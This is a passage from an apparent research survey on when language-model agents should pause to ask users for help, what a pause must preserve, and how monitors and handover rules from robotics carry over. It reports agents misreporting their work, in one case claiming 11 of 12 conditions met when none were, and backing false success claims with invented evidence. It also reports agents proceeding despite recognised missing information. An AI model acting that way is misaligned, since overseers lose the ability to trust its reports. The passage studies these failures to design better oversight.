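AFS makes some shortcuts impossible. For example, the agent cannot start an experiment until it has frozen a plan for it. If the agent cannot run an experiment as specified, it may not run a simpler one and report that as the original. It can investigate further, acquire what it lacks, ask, or declare the task infeasible. Allowing the agent to ask should make workarounds less attractive.

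### What a pause has to save

AFS projects run for tens of hours, and a person is present for a few minutes every few hours. The user chooses one of three levels of autonomy, from approving every decision to approving everything in advance. A question may wait for hours, so the system has to keep three things intact until the user answers.

The first is the state of the work. AFS saves a checkpoint after every turn and can resume after the program or the whole machine restarts. Actions outside the system need extra care. If the machine stops while an agent is submitting a job to another computer, the agent can't tell afterwards whether the job went through, and trying again might run it twice. AFS therefore records each job before submitting it, and uses that record to recover.

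The person also needs a question that makes sense on its own. In HiSentinel's tests, the simulated user received the question and the full instructions but not the history of the run. Neither that user nor a manager who has been away all afternoon could usefully answer "Should I go ahead?" A better question would name the two backup folders, say that a program wrote to one of them this morning, and ask which to delete. HiSentinel's messages met the standard for being grounded in evidence 76.8% of the time and for being specific enough to act on 73.5% of the time.

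The agent should check its instructions before it asks. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

Finally, the pause must preserve the facts behind the question, because an agent's summary is not always reliable. One AFS agent reported that it had met 11 of 12 conditions when its records matched none of them. In *Failure as a Process*, agents backed a claim of success with invented evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. AFS calculates whatever it can from its own records instead of relying on the agent's report. A pause message could likewise include the blocked command and its actual output. *Research-Native by Construction* describes the design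 and two completed projects but doesn't compare it with other systems, so it is unknown how much these measures help.

When the person replies, HiSentinel inserts the reply word for word and resumes the run from where it stopped. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes two ways to send a message while the agent is working. A queued message waits until the running tool calls finish, and the agent then continues with the new information. An interruption discards the rest of the current turn. Queuing is less disruptive for a change of preference, but only an interruption is quick enough when the agent is about to delete the wrong folder.

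A checkpoint saves the agent's work, but other things can change while the agent waits for an answer. A colleague may edit the same file or start using the folder that looked abandoned. The agent should therefore recheck the relevant facts before acting on the answer.

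## Which handover rules carry over to language-model agents

The robotics rules from HG-DAgger to ThriftyDAgger assume the learner and the demonstrator share one set of controls. A language-model agent usually shares only a text box with its user, so it lacks some of the signals those rules depend on. The table lists each rule with the closest equivalent an agent could use.

| Rule | Signal | What it requires | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Evidence for the equivalent |
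|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's judgement | Someone watching all the time | A user who interrupts the agent | Common in practice, but useless when nobody is watching |
| AIM | Predicted takeover | A record of past takeovers | A model trained on users' interventions | Weak: little better than asking at every step |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | The demonstrator's actions in recorded states | A monitor such as HiSentinel, trained on judged actions | One agent's success rate rose from 30% to 44% |
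| LazyDAgger | Measured disagreement, with two thresholds | A demonstrator who acts in the same state | A check that the answer has settled the question | Indirect: HiL-Bench agents must use the answers to pass |
| ThriftyDAgger's novelty | Disagreement within an ensemble | Several trained networks | Token probabilities, or disagreement between repeated runs | Moderate for spotting failed runs, poor halfway through one |
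| ThriftyDAgger's risk | Estimated chance of failure | A success signal and failed attempts | The predicted benefit of stepping in | Average gain of 7.8 points, on tasks that software can restart and score |
| ThriftyDAgger's budget | Rank among past scores | Past scores | A threshold that yields a chosen number of requests | Works, but random requests do nearly as well |
| Bayesian imitator | Spread among credible models of the demonstrator | The true model on the list | Probabilities for what the user might mean | Good on small tasks, without a guarantee |
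| KnowNo | Options left after calibration | Past cases with known answers | The same rule | Meets its target while the tasks and model settings stay the same |
| Fleet-DAgger | A priority score for each learner | An estimate of each learner's need | The Pairwise Coordination Policy | Within 0.07% of the lowest cost on small synthetic cases |

KnowNo carries over most directly, because it already uses a language model. Rules based on measured disagreement mostly don't carry over. Most of the other rules need a substitute for the signal they rely on.

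### Missing facts and missing skill

A robot arm that jams a ring against a cylinder lacks skill, which the person supplies by taking the controls, whereas a coding agent more often seems to lack a fact. HiL-Bench showed how much missing facts can matter, but Elfeki and colleagues chose its tasks so that models would fail without them, so it can't show how common each kind of gap is in ordinary work.

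In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 browsing tasks with an agent and could take over whenever they liked. They stepped in to correct mistakes and to break the agent out of loops. Some stepped in to state a preference they had left out, such as a brand of toothpaste, once they saw what the agent was choosing. Others took over because the agent couldn't operate a drop-down menu or get past a captcha. Users may therefore also have to do steps that the agent can't, at least on awkward websites.

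When the person supplies a fact, they usually provide no action to compare with the agent's. If an agent asks which backup folder to delete and the user types "the one from March", the squared distance between that reply and a delete command is meaningless. Actions are hard to compare even when the user edits the code directly, because two patches can differ in every line and still pass the same tests.

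Web browsing is an exception because the person and the agent click the same buttons. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict takeovers there, much as AIM does. The best model had an F1 score of 0.30 on interventions, compared with 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step. Its accuracy across all steps was 85.3%, the same as that of a model that never predicted an intervention.

Users rated a browsing agent that predicts when they will intervene 36.8% higher than the earlier agent, but 12 of the 16 people who rated it had never used the earlier one. The new agent also asked for confirmation only when it expected an intervention, so people may simply have liked getting fewer prompts.

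### Doubt about wording

A robot's action is a short list of numbers, so the spread within an ensemble measures uncertainty about the movement. A language model, however, can express one decision in many ways. An agent that is certain which folder to delete may still give similar probabilities to "delete", "remove" and "clear out" when it explains its plan. As with ThriftyDAgger's two good routes around an obstacle, the spread is wide but the agent has no reason to ask the demonstrator for help.

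*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) compared uncertainty in an agent's written reasoning with uncertainty in the short action that followed. GPT-5.2 labeled 2,411 steps from simulated household tasks as correct or incorrect. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen incorrect step has higher measured uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average token entropy scored 0.71 on the actions and 0.60 on the reasoning, probably partly because an action can be worded in fewer ways.

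*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that uncertainty can also be about meanings instead of words. One way to measure it is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If ten differently worded answers all name the March folder, the entropy is 0. If five name March and five name April, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions and compared the whole runs. When the ten runs took at most two different paths, 82–87% of the answers were correct, compared with 41–65% when they took four or more. Comparing runs comes close to replacing an ensemble, but it multiplies the computation, and an agent can't safely repeat a run that sends an email.

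Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the agent has the facts it needs. If a user wants a report by fiscal quarter and the agent uses calendar quarters in all ten runs, the runs agree and the entropy is 0.

Uncertainty may also become informative too late. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of web research and difficult exam questions. At the end of a run, confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no signal they tested averaged above 0.60.

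They attribute this to agents changing direction. In 87% of runs on one benchmark, the agent explicitly switched to a new line of search at least once, so its confidence at step 10 could refer to an approach it had dropped by step 20. They recommend letting the run finish and starting again if the final confidence is low. That suits research, where a failed search does no damage, but not an agent that deletes folders, or coding runs like those in *Failure as a Process*, where failures typically began within the first few steps.

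### Predicting what help would change

ThriftyDAgger's risk signal is an estimated chance of failure. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is the right quantity to estimate. They took 1,864 recorded runs by two open models on app control, household tasks and shopping. They restarted each run from every step except the last, inserted a correction and let the agent finish. The correction was the agent's own reflection, a critic's feedback, a stronger model's action or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

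In the app-control tasks, the agents' uncertainty identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. It was much worse at finding the step where a correction would help. The most useful signal for that was the probability the model gave that its own output was correct, but in a typical failed run, its ranking of the steps correlated at only 0.15 with how much advice from past failures helped at each step.

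Corrections could also make successful runs fail. Correcting successful app-control runs at a random step lowered the average success rate from 100% to as low as 86% for one model and 68% for the other, depending on the kind of correction. A high chance of failure is therefore not enough reason to step in, since some failing runs can't be saved and some that appear to be failing would have succeeded.

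The study's own monitor, VoS, predicts how much a correction would change the final score and steps in only when that prediction exceeds a threshold, which limits how many successful runs it disturbs. VoS raised scores in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Gains during execution ranged from 1.1 points for one model on app control to 18.6 for the same model on household tasks. Always stepping in gained 16.5 points on the household tasks, so choosing when to step in added little for an agent that failed nearly half the time.

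All of these corrections came from software, and the method needs tasks that a computer can restart thousands of times and score automatically. A computer can do neither with a request to tidy a shared folder. HiSentinel instead uses judgements made in hindsight, and seems to do limited harm. In the run where Zhao and colleagues counted its interventions, it rescued eight tasks and spoiled one, while a monitor that gave feedback every five steps rescued one and spoiled six.

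### Asking or carrying on: a worked example

Suppose an agent building a quarterly report assumes calendar quarters. This assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the agent wastes 40 steps. Interrupting the user is as bad as wasting 5 steps.

If an agent has a 30% chance of making a mistake that wastes 40 steps, carrying on wastes 0.3 × 40 = 12 steps on average. Asking avoids that waste but uses the equivalent of 5 steps, for a net saving of 7 steps. With the same step counts, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5/40, or 12.5%.

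*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general rule. A language model lists what the user might mean and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible replies and how each would change the best action. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

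The rule works only if the true meaning is on the agent's list, just as the Bayesian imitator needs the true demonstrator on its list. An agent that never considers fiscal quarters will assign zero value to asking about them.

The agent's estimate of the risk also has to be about right. If it believes the risk is 10% when it is really 30%, it expects asking to save only 4 steps, so it carries on, which takes 7 more steps on average than asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a similar rule for passing work to a stronger model. The paper proves a limit on the rule's losses that depends on how well calibrated the agent's beliefs are, but leaves open whether the token probabilities of current models are calibrated well enough.

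The reply has to be useful too. If it settles the matter only 40% of the time, asking saves 4.8 steps on average and is no longer worthwhile. Requests for approval can save even less. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if people caught the same share of mistakes here, a request would save only about 1.6 steps on average. It is better for the agent to ask a specific question, such as "Calendar or fiscal quarters?", than to ask "May I continue?"

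Suppose a wrong assumption would irreversibly destroy the only copy of a file, a loss equivalent to 1,000 steps. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.5%. An agent is unlikely to estimate such a small probability reliably, so a fixed rule to ask before irreversible actions is safer. The AFS system described in *Research-Native by Construction* always sends high-risk confirmations to the user, even at the highest level of autonomy.

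The agent can also make a mistake easier to undo. If it takes 2 steps to move the file to a holding folder, and undoing a mistake then takes 8, the expected total is 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 steps, slightly fewer than asking would take.

An agent loses less by asking if it can keep working while it waits. Suppose the loss from an interruption is 5 steps, made up of 2 for the user's attention and 3 for the agent's waiting time. If the agent has three steps of work that don't depend on the answer, it loses nothing by waiting, and asking is worthwhile above a 5% chance of a mistake. If it has no such work, it could spend the three steps building on its assumption. With a 30% chance that the assumption is wrong, the expected loss is 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9 steps, provided the agent can discard that work later.

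Other work can therefore be a reason to ask sooner, as Wang and colleagues proved for agents that can also search records. In their example, though, one unit of extra work changes the best first move from searching to asking only if the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. When several agents share one user, an agent deciding whether to ask should also consider how long its question would delay the other agents' questions.

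**If the agent puts off the question.** Gulati and colleagues propose an upper limit on what an answer is worth at time t:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C),

where C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If C is 0.6, the answer is worth at most 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 steps, so it is too late to ask. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is often false for code. It can also be far too pessimistic at the start of a run. If the very first action depends on the missing information, C is 1 and the answer counts as worthless, although the agent has wasted at most one step.

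### When an answer should return control

AIM and LazyDAgger return control to the learner when its action is close enough to the demonstrator's, and ThriftyDAgger also requires low risk. A language-model agent that asks a question may resume as soon as it receives any reply, even an ambiguous one, such as "the other one" when there are three folders to choose from.

A better test would compare the probabilities the agent assigns to its options before and after the reply. Suppose it assigned 55% to the March folder and 45% to the April folder before asking. If the reply changes these to 98% and 2%, the question is probably settled, but at 70% and 30% it isn't. The agent could also apply KnowNo's filter again and resume only if exactly one option passes.

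The gate should check the agent's first action after the reply as well as its certainty, because an agent doesn't always act on what it has recognized. Liu and colleagues found that some agents acknowledged that their task information was missing and went ahead anyway. A monitor such as HiSentinel, which already reviews every action, could do this check. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a suitable test for browsing agents, which replays a recorded run, inserts a new user message partway through, and lets the agent continue.

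Using two thresholds, as LazyDAgger does, also makes sense here. In the worked example, starting a conversation takes 5 steps, but a follow-up question might take only 1 while the user is still paying attention. The agent should then start asking when the chance of a mistake is above 5/40 (12.5%) and continue until it falls below 1/40 (2.5%).

Suppose a vague reply lowers the chance of a mistake from 30% to 8%. With a single threshold of 12.5%, the agent resumes. If it then opens a file that raises the chance to 15%, it has to interrupt the user again, at a penalty of 5. With the lower threshold for return, it would have asked a follow-up question right after the vague reply, at a penalty of 1. The agent should ask only a limited number of follow-ups, since the user may not know the answer either.

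If AFS rejects a reply as unusable, the agent stays paused. When one agent has started another and both are waiting for answers, the user answers the second agent's question first.

Sometimes the person keeps control after intervening. Guo and colleagues measured a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent acted again. One group of users rarely intervened until late in a task and then tended to finish it themselves, so a rule for returning control to the agent would have been of little use.

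### YRC-Bench: 23 methods, no consistent winner

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding who should be in control. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. Each method decides at every step whether the learner or an expert acts, so it covers both handover and return.

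The test is difficult because the learner masters one set of tasks without access to the expert, then faces unfamiliar tasks with the expert available. An agent that a company trains before releasing it to users is in a similar position.

To tune a gate without the expert, the researchers used the trained learner as the expert on the old tasks and a deliberately undertrained copy as the learner. They scored each gate by the reward earned minus a penalty for each step of the expert's help. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, it averages 0.2 per step, so a 50% penalty deducts 0.1 for each step of help. They repeated this for penalties from 0% to 100% and combined the results.

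Across more than 2,600 trained policies, no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking the expert at random, at a tuned rate, beat more elaborate methods in several environments. In many, even the best method performed well below a near-optimal gate that had trained on the test tasks with the expert present.

Tuning the simple gates under the true test conditions helped little in most environments, so the tuning procedure was not the main weakness. Replacing them with neural networks trained on the test tasks greatly improved results in 10 of the 19 environments, which suggests that a threshold on one uncertainty score is too crude. Among the gates trained under test conditions, those given direct observations of the environment also tended to beat those given only the learner's internal signals. This is a reason to give an agent's monitor the full history instead of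 a single confidence score.

The benchmark probably overrates random requests because it penalizes each step of help but not switches in control, which is equivalent to setting the latency L in supervisor burden to zero. Many of the 23 methods were also variants of the same idea, so that idea's wins could be divided among them. The experts were programs, and none of the learners was a language-model agent.

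ReDAct found a similar pattern with language models. Its agent passes individual decisions from a smaller model to a larger one when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which Piatrashyn and colleagues set to produce a chosen number of requests per task. In household tasks, one smaller model succeeded 68% of the time alone and 81% with the best uncertainty measure, slightly more than the larger model's 78%. Passing on decisions at random gave 77%, so most of the gain came from having the larger model make some of the decisions, regardless of which ones.

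### DAgger for coding agents

DAgger itself carries over well when the demonstrator is another model. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two coding agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate a 30-billion-parameter teacher. As in the original DAgger, a random draw at each turn decided which model acted, and the teacher acted less often over time. The teacher labelled every turn.

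The table shows the share of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that each student solved.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores its words | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts each run, teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Coin toss at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

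DAgger leads cloning by about 20 tasks with the smaller student and 30 with the larger. The smaller gap could partly be luck, but the ranking is the same for both students. The agents are weak by current standards, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

The researchers also measured the gap between the smaller student's word probabilities and the teacher's in states that the student had reached by itself. With cloning, this gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this pattern from compounding error. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), in which the teacher finished runs that the student began, also found that cloned agents drift further from familiar states as a run goes on.

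Coin tosses are a problem for human drivers because they perceive lag, but this doesn't affect a teacher model, which may be why the coin toss could do better than a single switch here. But the method has no gate to reduce the demonstrator's work, so a person in the teacher's place would have to write an action for every turn of every run.

The teacher also supplies only skill, because it sees the same instructions as the student and knows no more about whether the user wants fiscal or calendar quarters. DAgger training can teach an agent to search a codebase or recover from a bad edit, but it can't supply details the user left out.

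### When the agent doesn't learn from the answer

A person who helps ThriftyDAgger's robot rescues the current attempt and provides training data for later ones. The agents in HiL-Bench and *Value of Information* use an answer only for the current task. Their models don't change afterwards, so they may be uncertain about the same thing next time.

The Bayesian imitator and AIM request help less often over time, but language-model agents with fixed models can't be expected to do the same. A fixed model does keep KnowNo's threshold valid for longer if the tasks and settings don't change.

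Saving answers in a file that the agent reads before each task would recover part of the benefit. In the worked example, a 5% chance of a mistake means an expected loss of 2 steps, less than the 5 lost by interrupting the user, so asking isn't worthwhile. If the same doubt arises in four tasks, one saved answer prevents an expected loss of 8 steps, and asking becomes worthwhile. The agent also needs a way to notice when a saved answer is out of date, because users may change their minds, as the demonstrators did in the ConformalDAgger experiments.
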